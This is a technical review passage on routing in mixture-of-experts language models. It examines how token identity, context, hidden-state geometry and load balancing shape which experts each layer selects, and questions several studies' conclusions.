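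Bandarkar and colleagues made the same comparison between subjects, using English texts on mathematics and medicine. Routing for these texts differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern for languages, although the differences were smaller. This is some of the better evidence that routing responds to topic, because differences caused mainly by vocabulary should be greatest in the early layers, as they are for languages. But the mathematics and medical texts were instructions and questions, while the general texts were ordinary sentences, so format may have contributed to the differences.

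The researchers also looked for individual experts that were much more active for other languages than for English, or for mathematics or medicine than for general text. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, no expert in any of the four models belonged to both a language group and a task group. The researchers see this as strong evidence that the models separate language from task knowledge, but the groups may be too small to support that conclusion. In the 28 middle layers of Qwen3, they selected only 22 of 3,584 experts for mathematics, so two unrelated groups could easily have no experts in common.

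## Early routers compared with later ones

The first routers in a model respond mainly to the token itself. They still send many words with the same part of speech or related meanings to the same experts, because such words have similar embeddings. Later routers are more likely to send the same token to different experts in different contexts, but the token's identity still matters. In every layer of Qwen3.5, two occurrences of the same token share more experts than two different tokens do.

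### What information reaches the first router

In a model whose first layer has experts, the router receives the token's embedding plus whatever one attention stage has added to it. That stage multiplies the embeddings of the token and all earlier tokens by a learned matrix, then adds up the results in proportion to a set of attention weights. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the logit for an expert whose router row is r is

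h = r · x + Σ wₚ (r · V xₚ), summed over positions p up to the current token

Here x is the token's own embedding, xₚ is the embedding at position p, wₚ is the attention weight for that position and V is the matrix. (Real models have several sets of weights and matrices per layer and add the results.) The first term is the same whenever the token occurs. The second depends on the context, so "river" can raise one expert's score for a following "bank", and "central" can raise another's. A first-layer router can therefore separate two senses of a word if a nearby word indicates which one is meant.

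Attention in the first layer uses embeddings that don't yet contain any context. In "the strong current wore away the bank", the best clue to the meaning of "bank" is "current", which is itself ambiguous. First-layer attention uses the same embedding for "current" here as in "current account". By the second layer, the hidden state of "current" can include information from "strong", which attention can pass on to "bank".

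The first router isn't always in the first layer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, note that DeepSeek-V2-Lite has an ordinary feed-forward network in its first layer, so its first router receives a hidden state that has already been through two attention stages. In *DeepSeek-V4*, three layers with hash-based assignment come before the first learned router. These layers replaced the dense ones at the start of DeepSeek-V3, so their use is not evidence that hash-based assignment beats a learned router at that depth.

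### The layer profile of Qwen3.5

The programming experiment by Hayashi and colleagues provides the most detailed comparison of layers. They prompted Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and selects 8 of 256 experts in each, for a C function to sort a million integers, about 80% of them already in order. Where the next token was uncertain, they followed several of the options. This produced 851 complete programs, 691 of which compiled.

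The researchers then had to find corresponding tokens. They could not match tokens by position, because a comment in one program shifts all the code after it. They compiled the programs with optimization turned off and grouped those that produced identical assembly code. This gave 189 groups, the largest two containing 219 and 201 programs. The code itself was the same within a group, so a text-matching tool could line up the tokens. They also compared programs from different groups.

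The table gives the average expert overlap at eight of the layers, which the researchers number from 0. The overlap expected by chance would be 0.016 if the router used all experts equally.

| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, other programs | Different tokens, equivalent programs | Different tokens, other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
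| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.177 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.116 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 0.118 |

In equivalent programs, two occurrences of the same token share about 7.2 of their eight experts in layer 0 and about 6 in layer 20. Two different tokens share about 1.3 in layer 0 and 2.9 in layer 14, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

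Context matters more in the middle layers than in the first ones, but token identity still matters more than context there. Even at layer 14, where different tokens overlap most, the same token in two non-equivalent programs shares about 5.2 experts, compared with 2.9 for different tokens. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that token identity dominates in the first layers, which is well supported, and that context dominates in the middle ones, which goes too far.

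The first two columns give a rough measure of how much context matters, because the token is the same in both and only the similarity of the programs differs. Overlap is lower for non-equivalent programs than for equivalent ones, by 14% in layer 0, 22% to 27% in layers 4 to 34, and 35% in layer 38. By this measure, context has some effect from the first layer onwards and the most effect near the end. However, the two columns may contain different mixtures of tokens, which could account for part of the difference.

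All these programs are responses to the same prompt, so even the non-equivalent ones provide similar contexts. The word "return" in a C program would probably have fewer experts in common with the same word in a novel.

The increase for different tokens is harder to interpret. Hayashi and colleagues suggest tokens in the same context develop similar hidden states and so go to similar experts. But the overlap at layer 14 was 0.223 whether or not the programs were equivalent, which suggests the immediate context made little difference. Two tokens might share experts there just because both belong to this task, or because the router uses a few experts for almost everything. One expert received 67% of all tokens at that layer.

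A second comparison gives better evidence that context affects routing. The researchers took 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to some token and tracked them after they diverged. Over the next 200 tokens, the overlap fell from 0.257 to 0.086 between different tokens and from 0.578 to 0.294 between identical tokens. Popular experts alone should add about the same overlap throughout, so they could explain the decline only if the kind of text also changed, for example because one program had moved on to comments while the other was still in code.

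Same-token overlap in equivalent programs falls until about layer 26 and then partly recovers, so routing doesn't shift steadily from token to context. Routes for different languages follow a similar pattern, differing most in the first and last layers. The type of attention doesn't seem to explain the change in overlap. Three quarters of Qwen3.5's layers use linear attention, which takes less compute, and the researchers found no significant difference in overlap between those layers and the rest.

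These results come from one model and one coding prompt, and the researchers warn that ordinary language may behave differently. The alignment covered only about 26% of the tokens. The researchers also turned off the reasoning the model usually does before it answers, and the model wrote some of that reasoning into the programs as comments, although the prompt asked for none.

### "Apple" in everyday and programming contexts

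Wang and colleagues' experiment with "apple" involves a much larger change of context. In gpt-oss-20b, the experts selected for an everyday "apple" and a programming "apple" overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones, the same direction of change as in Qwen3.5. But Wang and colleagues show the selected experts in plots without calculating the overlap, and they test only this word and one six-token sentence. They also don't compare two everyday uses of "apple", so the decline could reflect any change of wording rather than the change of meaning specifically.

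They attribute this to hidden states starting close to the embeddings and taking in more context at each attention stage. They also found that the hidden states of different tokens in a text become more alike with depth in gpt-oss-20b. That could make different tokens share more experts in later layers, as they do in the middle of Qwen3.5. But hidden states did not become more alike in Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained with a different optimizer and balancing method.

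Wang and colleagues suggest that late hidden states may represent the model's upcoming output more than its input. This fits the finding in *OLMoE* that experts in later layers specialize more by the predicted token than by the current one. A late router could then send two occurrences of "apple" to different experts because different words are likely to follow, even if both refer to the fruit.

### Where a routing score comes from

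Li and colleagues measured the contribution of context more directly by splitting router logits into parts. A hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier attention stages and experts have added. Multiplying each part by the router matrix separately gives that part's contribution to every expert's score. (The layer rescales the hidden state before routing, and the method applies the same scaling factor to every part.)

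For example, suppose the hidden state (2, 1) in the toy router from the first section is the sum of an embedding of (1.5, 0), an attention output of (0, 0.5) and an output of (0.5, 0.5) from earlier experts.

| Source | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.55 |
| Attention | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Earlier experts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
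| Total logit | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | |

Li and colleagues measure a source's influence by the variance of its contributions to the scores across experts. A source that adds 5 to every score has a variance of 0 and does not affect which experts the layer selects. In this example, the embedding has by far the most influence.

The analysis covered OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using the first 32 tokens of web texts. The embedding strongly influenced the first two routers, but its influence then declined rapidly with depth. In OLMoE, attention usually contributed more than earlier experts to the router scores in the first four layers, and earlier experts contributed more after that. The pattern was similar for mathematics problems.

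This supports the idea that early routers depend most on the token, but the decline probably exaggerates how quickly token identity loses importance. If an expert in the first layer receives every "bank" and adds a similar vector each time, that vector can still carry the token's identity to later routers. The method would attribute this influence to the expert and not to the embedding. Qwen3.5 is a different model, but its same-token overlap of about 0.6 in the middle layers suggests that this indirect influence is substantial.

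The variance is also limited because it measures differences between experts, not between tokens. A source that adds the same vector to every token could have a large variance, yet it would push all tokens towards the same experts instead of separating them. In OLMoE, removing one second-layer expert's contribution to the router scores in three later layers changed the ranking of the selected experts far more than removing the contribution of any other expert in its layer. To find out whether an expert with this much influence helps to group tokens, one would have to measure how much its contribution varies from token to token.

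The same study shows how early routers can group words by part of speech without using grammatical context. Li and colleagues plotted only the scores that came from the embeddings, using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Most tokens clustered by part of speech. Function words formed separate clusters, while nouns, verbs and other content words were more mixed. The researchers suggest this is because a content word such as "drink" can be a noun or a verb.

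"Drink" has the same embedding as a noun and as a verb, so these clusters can reflect only a word's typical part of speech. This may also explain why removing the first layers from the expert path made part of speech harder to predict than removing the last layers did in some of the models that Antoine and colleagues studied.

### A fixed token late in a reasoning trace

*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* compares solution markers to test whether context affects routing after the model has written a long text. The routes clustered by mathematics problem, but the token the model was processing when it produced the marker may also have differed.

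A second test in the study is less open to this objection. Users can set the reasoning effort of gpt-oss models to low, medium or high, and a fixed sequence of three tokens opens the final answer. The routes for this sequence clustered by effort level, with less than 1% of neighbouring routes from a different level. The model produces the first token while processing the token before it, which may vary, but it produces the second and third while processing the first and second, which are always the same. If the routes still clustered with the first token's route left out, only context could explain the clusters.

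These routes combine all the layers, so they don't show in which layers context has its effect. The study compares layers in another experiment, which uses routes to choose among 64 answers to the same problem. The method picks the answer whose route is most similar to those of its ten nearest neighbours, on the assumption that answers reached in similar ways are more likely to be right. It worked almost as well with routes from only the first tenth of the layers, with accuracy within 1.7 percentage points of the result for all the layers.

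The simpler explanation for this is that the answers share tokens, but it could also mean that early routers already respond to much of the preceding reasoning. By default, the method averages the routes for 16 tokens, starting with the marker that opens the answer, so the window usually includes the beginning of the answer. Two solutions that both answer "42" contain the same tokens there, so routers that responded only to token identity would still give them similar routes.

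A stricter version that used only the marker chose a correct answer to mathematics and science questions 71.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the longer window and 66.3% for a random choice. So the routes contain some information about the answer before the model writes it. Running the stricter version on the first layers alone would show whether the early routers' choices contain any of that information.

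### First-layer groups in small models

Some small models seem to group tokens by meaning from the first layer. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained models with four layers and 256 experts per layer on Wikipedia articles. The router learns a vector for each expert and scores the expert by the cosine similarity between that vector and the hidden state, so the length of the hidden state doesn't affect the score.

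The table shows some of the results of tracing the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews" through the first layer.

| Token | Weight of its top expert | Typical tokens of that expert |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0.95 | film, Qu, movie |
| released | 0.89 | recorded, released, built |
| December | 0.74 | August, September, July |
| and | 0.69 | and, but, or |
| 1995 | 0.56 | Tri, cost, red |
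| positive | 0.81 | is, Bell, Mah |

"December" is grouped with other months and "film" with "movie", but the groups for "1995" and "positive" have no obvious theme. According to Ternovtsii and Bilak, the first layer mostly captures patterns of spelling and word pieces, while the second captures themes such as weather and education, as well as grammatical groups such as superlatives.

The router could group months without using context, since "August" and "September" probably have similar embeddings. A router that saw only the embeddings would also send the adjective "august", meaning dignified, to the months expert if the word was capitalized at the start of a sentence and the tokenizer gave it the same ID as the month.

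The researchers also tested 100 words that the tokenizer splits into two to five pieces, each in ten different sentences. In the first layer, the pieces of a word had the same top expert about 45% of the time, compared with 0.4% by chance. The figure was similar in the other three layers. Tokens with different IDs therefore often shared an expert even in the first layer. Attention may pass information from one piece to the next, or the pieces may have similar embeddings because they occur in similar words.

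Cosine routing doesn't seem to cause these groups. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained matching models with ordinary routers, and in the first layer the pieces of a word shared a top expert equally often with both types of router. Three language models classified the experts in both types of model from lists of their characteristic tokens. They labeled 44% to 54% of the experts as syntactic, a category that included punctuation and word endings, and 18% to 37% as semantic. The proportions did not differ significantly between the two types of router.

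The comparison of "muddy river bank" with "The central bank", described earlier, used a different model, which has eight layers. The overlap at the first of its three routing steps was only 14%, which looks very different from the 0.83 in the first layer of Qwen3.5. But all three steps are within a single layer, and Ternovtsii and Bilak don't identify which one. If it is a late layer, the result doesn't conflict with the others.

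The findings reported for this model's first layer mostly concern grammar. There, 77 experts strongly favoured function words, which made up over 98% of the tokens received by the most specialized of these experts. One expert handled "were", "are", "both" and "each", which differ in spelling and frequency.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the apparent conflict arises because "grouping by meaning" can refer to two things. One is sending words with related meanings, such as "August" and "September", to the same expert. A first-layer router can do this without context because the words have similar embeddings. The other is sending "bank" to different experts depending on its sense, which requires context. A first layer can therefore have many experts for months and film words even if its routing depends almost entirely on token identity.

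The studies also differ greatly in how much they change the context. Hayashi and colleagues compared programs written for the same prompt, while the two phrases with "bank" share almost no other words. Even if the two models routed tokens identically, the programs would show a much higher overlap.

A router that selects 4 of 1,024 experts divides the space of hidden states more finely than one that selects 8 of 256, so a small shift in the hidden state is more likely to change the selection. In the model with 1,024 experts, each expert has a single hidden unit, and several experts may be nearly interchangeable. Two uses of "bank" could then go to different experts but produce similar outputs.

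Depth may also mean something different in small models. With only eight layers, a model may need to use context in its first or second layer, while a 40-layer model can do this later. Comparing layers by relative position would not fully solve this problem, because the first router in either model follows only one attention stage.

Finally, overlap can fall with depth even if context affects the scores no more in later layers than in earlier ones. Suppose a layer selects two of four experts, and a change of context adds 0.3 to the third expert's logit. If the logits are 5, 4, 1 and 0, the selection stays the same. If they are 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, the third expert rises to 2.3 and replaces the second.

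Scores became flatter with depth in the eight-layer model. When Ternovtsii and Bilak converted the scores for all 1,024 experts into probabilities, the highest probability averaged 0.29 in the first layer and 0.09 in the last. Lower overlap in the later layers could therefore come partly from experts having closer scores. Comparing all the logits, not just the selected sets, would show how much of the change comes from context.

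## The argument that routing only reflects similar hidden states

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a single explanation for the patterns described so far. They argue that tokens share experts because the tokens' hidden states are similar, so specialization is a property of the hidden states, not of the router.

The argument starts from the fact that the router is a linear map. It multiplies every hidden state x by the same matrix W, so the difference between two tokens' logits depends only on the difference between their hidden states:

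W xᵢ − W xⱼ = W(xᵢ − xⱼ)

This holds for most of the models covered so far. The load-balancing biases in some models don't affect it, because they are the same for every token and cancel out.

Similar hidden states therefore get similar logits, and tokens with similar logits should mostly go to the same experts. If an expert specializes in months, for example, that is because the model gave the months similar hidden states before the router scored them.

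### The first proposition

Wang and colleagues state the argument as an upper limit on how much two tokens' logits can differ:

‖W xᵢ − W xⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖

The bars around a vector denote its length, and the bars around a matrix denote the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. Π keeps the main directions of the hidden states, the few that account for most of their size in a sample of text, and I − Π keeps all the others. The difference between two tokens' logits is at most the difference between their hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by how strongly the router responds to those directions, plus a remainder from the other directions. If the remainder is negligible, tokens that are close along the main directions must have similar logits.

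The four-expert router from the first section has rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The hidden state (2, 1) has logits 2, 1, 3 and −2, and the hidden state (2.1, 1) has logits 2.1, 1, 3.1 and −2.1. Three of the logits differ by 0.1, so the distance between the two lists is √3 × 0.1, or about 0.17. If Π keeps only the first number of each hidden state, ‖WΠ‖ is √3 and the limit is also √3 × 0.1. The remainder is zero because the second numbers are equal. Both tokens go to experts 3 and 1, which have the highest logits.

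To check the proposition, Wang and colleagues ran 16 passages of web text through five models and compared every pair of tokens at the middle layer. They plotted the distance between hidden states against the distance between logits, and the points formed a triangle. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar logits, but pairs with very different hidden states could have similar or different logits.

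The narrow corner of the triangle is weak evidence about trained routers because any fixed matrix, even a random one, would produce such a corner. The limit is also loose in practice, as the actual differences between logits in DeepSeek-V2-Lite were far below it.

The same relationship held for whole passages in a comparison of 100 from web text and 100 from mathematics. Passages with similar average hidden states used similar experts, and pairs from different sources had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same source. This could explain why experts seem to specialize by domain, but it does not show whether the hidden states differ because of subject, vocabulary or format.

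### Near-ties and minor directions

Similar logits can select different experts because top-k selection has a sharp cutoff. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the selection stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest unselected one. For the hidden state (2, 1) in the toy router, the gap is 1, so changes below 0.5 can't alter the selection. For (1.05, 0.95), the gap is only 0.1, so changes just over 0.05 can replace an expert.

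Such near-ties are common in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same text through different software, so that the two runs differed only in how they rounded numbers. About 10% of the routing decisions had at least one different expert, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Mixtral's routes were much less sensitive to rounding, perhaps because it has only 8 experts per layer. Qwen3 has 128, so it probably has more experts close to the cutoff.

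This weakens the argument only slightly. If one of eight selected experts changes, the two sets still overlap by 7/9, or 0.78. Similar hidden states should therefore lead to similar sets of experts, though often not identical ones.

A bigger problem is deciding which hidden states count as similar. Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions of hidden states with 2,048 dimensions. The top expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only be experts swapping ranks. Still, the remainder in the proposition doesn't seem negligible for the lower-ranked experts.

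In a stricter comparison across four models, Labzin and colleagues tried to recover the selected experts from the directions in which hidden states vary most, using only as many directions as the router reads (15 to 63). This recovered 41% to 80% of the selected experts, while the router's own directions recovered about 99%. Two hidden states can therefore be close in most of the ways that hidden states vary and still differ in the directions the router reads.

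### Is similarity necessary?

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert use. "Sufficient" is reasonable, except for near-ties. "Necessary" would mean that tokens with similar routes must have similar hidden states, but the toy router sends (2, 1) and (20, 1) to the same two experts even though these hidden states are far apart. In a real model, hidden states can also differ in the many directions that do not affect the router's choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that dissimilar hidden states can share experts.

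Even if the argument is otherwise right, the fact that two tokens share an expert doesn't show that the model represents them similarly.

### Does the grouping belong to the hidden states?

The claim that specialization doesn't come from the router has some experimental support. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) trained small models with four experts per layer on Wikipedia in four languages. A model whose routers kept their random initial weights throughout training reached a perplexity of 9.81, slightly better than the 9.91 of a model with learned routers. Giving the routers new random weights at every training step raised perplexity to 11.75, so the routing in these models had to be consistent but didn't have to be learned.

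The layer in *Self-Routing* uses some entries of the hidden state directly as logits. In a model the size of GPT-2, it performed about as well as a learned router, which leads to a similar conclusion.

But these results also show that hidden states adapt to the routing. Fan and colleagues suggest that the embeddings adjust to the frozen router during training. In *Self-Routing*, tokens with different top experts formed clearer clusters in the hidden-state entries used for routing than in other entries. The choice of entries was arbitrary, so the clusters must have formed there because the layer used them for routing. The hidden states did not already contain a fixed set of groups for any router to find.

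Models can also perform equally well when their routers group tokens differently. In the small bilingual model described earlier, a frozen router grouped words by grammatical category much less than a learned one did.

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain how a router and its experts develop together. When the router sends a token to an expert, training changes both the expert's row in the router and the expert's input weights by multiples of that token's hidden state. Each row therefore becomes a weighted sum of the hidden states its expert has received, and new tokens with similar hidden states score highly for that expert. They tested this by replacing each row with a running average of the expert's past hidden states. Perplexity in a model with a billion parameters rose by only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40.

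This supports the view that routers mostly sort tokens by similarity. Since the experts' outputs become part of the hidden state, routing in one layer also helps determine which tokens are similar in the next, and so influences how they are routed there.

The same hidden states can also be grouped in more than one way. The toy router sends (2, 1) to experts 3 and 1, and (1, 2) to experts 3 and 2. A router with rows (1, 1), (2, 2), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) would send both to experts 1 and 2. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained only the last router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. This changed the models' success rates on competition mathematics, although that router still received the same hidden states for any given text. So the route depends on both the hidden state and the router, a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues make.

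### Load balancing and what tokens share

The second proposition of Wang and colleagues is about training. They write each hidden state in a batch as

xᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is what all the tokens share and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. The ξᵢ average out to zero. The proposition states that a router trained to balance the load will end up with

W μ ≈ (c, c, …, c)

The shared part adds the same amount c to every expert's logit, so it doesn't affect which experts the layer selects.

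The proof uses a simplified penalty, the squared difference between the experts' average probabilities and an even split. When logits are small, softmax gives each of N experts a probability of about (1 + its logit − the average logit)/N. Averaging over the batch cancels the ξᵢ and leaves only the logits for μ, so the penalty is close to zero only if those logits are all equal.

For example, suppose two tokens have hidden states (5, 1) and (5, −1), so μ is (5, 0). A router with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1) gives the first token logits of 11 and 4 and the second token logits of 9 and 6, so both go to expert 1. Changing the router's first row to (1, 1) gives the first token logits of 6 and 4 and the second token logits of 4 and 6. The shared part now adds 5 to both experts' logits, and the tokens go to different experts.

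The assumption of small logits is a weakness because the effect should matter most when the shared part is large, which makes the logits large. Wang and colleagues also expect only a partial effect in practice, since training mainly optimizes text prediction.

In gpt-oss-20b, hidden states become more alike with depth, but the router's outputs do not after layer 11, and the router responds only weakly to the direction those states share. Two models trained without a balancing penalty did not show this pattern, but they also used a different optimizer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of load balancing.

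In a better-controlled experiment, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models from the same starting weights, one with a balancing penalty and the other with the bias method. The average cosine similarity between router rows in three layers was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. They attribute the difference to the penalty adding a common component to every row, which they argue makes experts harder to tell apart.

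The similarity alone doesn't establish that. Adding (5, 0) to both rows of the last example, (1, 1) and (1, −1), raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.95. But it shifts both experts' logits equally, so it changes no selection, as the second proposition allows. Subtracting the average row before comparing them would show whether the differences between experts had shrunk.

### Balancing over small batches

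The second proposition may explain a result in *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Developers divide each training batch among many chips, and common training software calculated the balancing penalty separately on each chip. A chip may hold only a few sequences of text, often from a single domain. The penalty then pushes the router to spread the tokens on that chip across all the experts, even when every sequence is code.

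Qiu and colleagues compared this with balancing over the whole batch. With the small batches, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 for code or mathematics. With the whole batch, many experts exceeded 0.20 for mathematics. The models also predicted text better. These are the perplexities for a model with 3.4 billion parameters:

| Text used for balancing | Balancing penalty | Bias method |
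|---|---|---|
| 4 sequences | 8.167 | 8.521 |
| 512 sequences | 8.038 | 8.080 |
| Random tokens from all 512, as many as in 4 sequences | 8.041 | not tested |

The last row shows that the variety of the text matters, not the number of tokens.

In terms of the proposition, if every text in a batch is code, "being code" is part of μ, and the penalty trains the router to ignore it. In a mixed batch, it is one of the differences between tokens that the router can use. This could explain the penalty's effect, but not why the bias method also did worse with small batches, since that method doesn't train the router to ignore anything. A simpler explanation for both methods is that no expert can specialize in a text's subject if training forces each text to use all experts about equally.

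Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect with four balancing methods in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts and measured the extent to which each expert's tokens came from a single language. Balancing over more sequences let experts specialize more without leaving experts underused, and the choice of method made little difference once balancing covered enough sequences. The effect also appeared in a model 35 times larger. However, languages with different scripts have mostly different tokens, so this test can't show whether experts specialize by language or group tokens by surface form.

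Qiu and colleagues suggest that small balancing batches partly explain why researchers found little specialization by subject in Mixtral and OpenMoE. If so, the weak effect of subject in those models reflects a detail of the training software more than a general property of routers.

### Solutions to the same problem

If routes follow hidden states, describing what a router groups together requires knowing what makes hidden states similar. Wang and colleagues therefore consider specialization at least as hard to understand as hidden states, and give several examples of unexpected routing.

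One analysis compared the experts that three mixture-of-experts models used to process solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models. For each solution, the researchers took the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing, then calculated the overlap between sets. The sets overlapped by about 60% for different models' solutions to the same problem, roughly as much as for one model's solutions to different problems. They overlapped much more for repeated solutions to one problem by the same model.

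A model's writing style thus seems to affect routing about as much as the problem does. The problem may still have an effect, but measuring it would require comparing the 60% with the overlap between different models' solutions to different problems, and the study always kept either the model or the problem the same. The 60% is also hard to judge without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. If a router used its experts almost evenly, handling 80% of the routing would take about 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67%.

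### Prompts and generated text

A model may also route tokens differently when it reads a prompt than when it writes the reply. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the concept to explain, the style of the explanation or the language of the solution. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. While it wrote the replies, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. They conclude that routing on the prompt does not predict routing during generation.

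Other studies found that the experts a model uses most in the prompt at least roughly match those it uses most in the reply. *ELDR* (2026), which describes a method for assigning requests to machines, compared how often models used each expert in the prompt and in the reply, with 1,000 requests per setting. The correlation was strong in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and substantial in gpt-oss-120b. When prompts were paired with the wrong replies, the average correlation was only 0.18, so experts that are popular across requests can't account for most of the relationship. *Patterns behind Chaos* (2025) reports that the five most-used experts in the prompt included about 60% of the five most-used in the reply.

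These findings are compatible. A prompt's language and type of task may indicate broadly which experts the reply will use, even though two almost identical prompts can lead to very different replies. Prompts are informative, but on their own they are a poor basis for detailed claims about an expert.

### Unrelated texts in the last layers

In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b sent a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon to nearly identical experts while processing them. Wang and colleagues then removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, keeping the 12 used most for a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics. It rose substantially when the text included replies, so the removed experts do matter during generation.

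The researchers suspect that this happens because late hidden states reflect the upcoming output, and gpt-oss-20b starts every reply with the same markers and similar phrases. In support of this, the effect was weaker without the chat format, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT, which isn't a reasoning model, showed no comparable effect. Chat training may also contribute, because it usually scores a model only on its replies. In the last layer, the experts chosen for a prompt token affect only the prediction of the next token, so training on replies would do little to keep those choices distinct.

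Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in models that don't normally show it, by repeating the input up to 12 times. Repetition made the hidden states within a text more alike, and unrelated texts began to use the same experts. This is better evidence for the geometric argument than the triangle, because the researchers changed the hidden states and the routing changed with them.

According to the abstract, near-identical expert use in deep layers is especially marked in reasoning models, but *DBES* (2026) found the opposite pattern in one of them. In DeepSeek-R1, the similarity of expert choices between subject domains was above 0.9 in the first layer and fell steadily with depth until the domains were clearly separate at the end. In Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the domains became more alike again in the last layers.

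## Experts that receive several unrelated kinds of token

Many experts may receive tokens that have no single property in common, such as a language or a part of speech, although most of the studies described so far look for one. Lasy and colleagues describe an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b that receives words for injuries ("bruised", "blister"), names of electronic components ("diode", "resistor"), the last pieces of brand names, and punctuation in code and formulas.

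### Two hypotheses

A layer has far fewer experts than text has fine-grained kinds of content. Lasy and colleagues call these kinds micro-domains and give anatomy, diseases and medical procedures as examples. Some experts therefore have to handle several micro-domains, which may be unrelated.

The Domain Specialisation Hypothesis is that related micro-domains share an expert. For example, one expert might receive anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and could be called the medical expert. The Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis is that an expert receives unrelated micro-domains, such as the injuries and diodes above, so the only way to describe it is to list them. The two hypotheses are ends of a scale, and a real expert could fall anywhere between them.

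### Sparse autoencoders

Testing the hypotheses requires a list of micro-domains that doesn't depend on a researcher's own categories. The individual entries of a hidden state can't serve as this list, because a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model can represent more concepts than its hidden state has entries by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together.

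A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder calculates an activation z for each of many features and sets all but the largest few to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from the features' directions d:

x ≈ b + Σ z_f d_f, summed over the active features f

Here b is a fixed vector. Training reduces the difference between x and its rebuilt version. For OLMoE, whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token. For gpt-oss-20b they used existing autoencoders with 131,072 features. A language model can describe a feature from the texts in which the feature is most active.

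Features are useful for studying routing because the router is linear, so each feature raises or lowers an expert's logit by a definite amount. However, these autoencoders read the hidden state before the layer's attention stage, while the router reads it afterwards, so the features leave out any context that attention adds.

They still predict routes fairly well. Lasy and colleagues trained a classifier for each expert to predict from the features whether the router would select it. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found):

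F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 was 0.73 with autoencoder features, 0.59 with an equal number of hidden-state entries, and 0.30 with only the token. The F1 with features fell to 0.44 in layer 16, where the autoencoder failed to reproduce 19% of the variance in the hidden states.

### Why unrelated kinds might share an expert

One argument for the superposed view comes from superposition in neurons. "Liver cancer" involves both anatomy and disease, so an expert that handled both would need to keep them apart while processing the same token. Bruises and diodes rarely occur together, so an expert could use the same neurons for both with little interference. Roller and colleagues' results fit this argument, since they tested fixed routing tables and found that perplexity was worse when similar tokens shared an expert.

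But sharing an expert can also help, because related kinds of token often need similar processing, which the expert could learn once and use for both. The router also gives similar hidden states similar logits, so it can keep related kinds together more easily than it can separate them. The superposition account of neurons is disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main function with related offshoots.

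An expert could receive unrelated kinds of token for reasons other than low interference. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron or attention head can respond to several concepts without superposition, and the same could be true of an expert.

The other argument is that balancing load over small batches, as described earlier, spreads every text over all the experts, so each expert receives some tokens from medical texts, some from legal texts and some from code.

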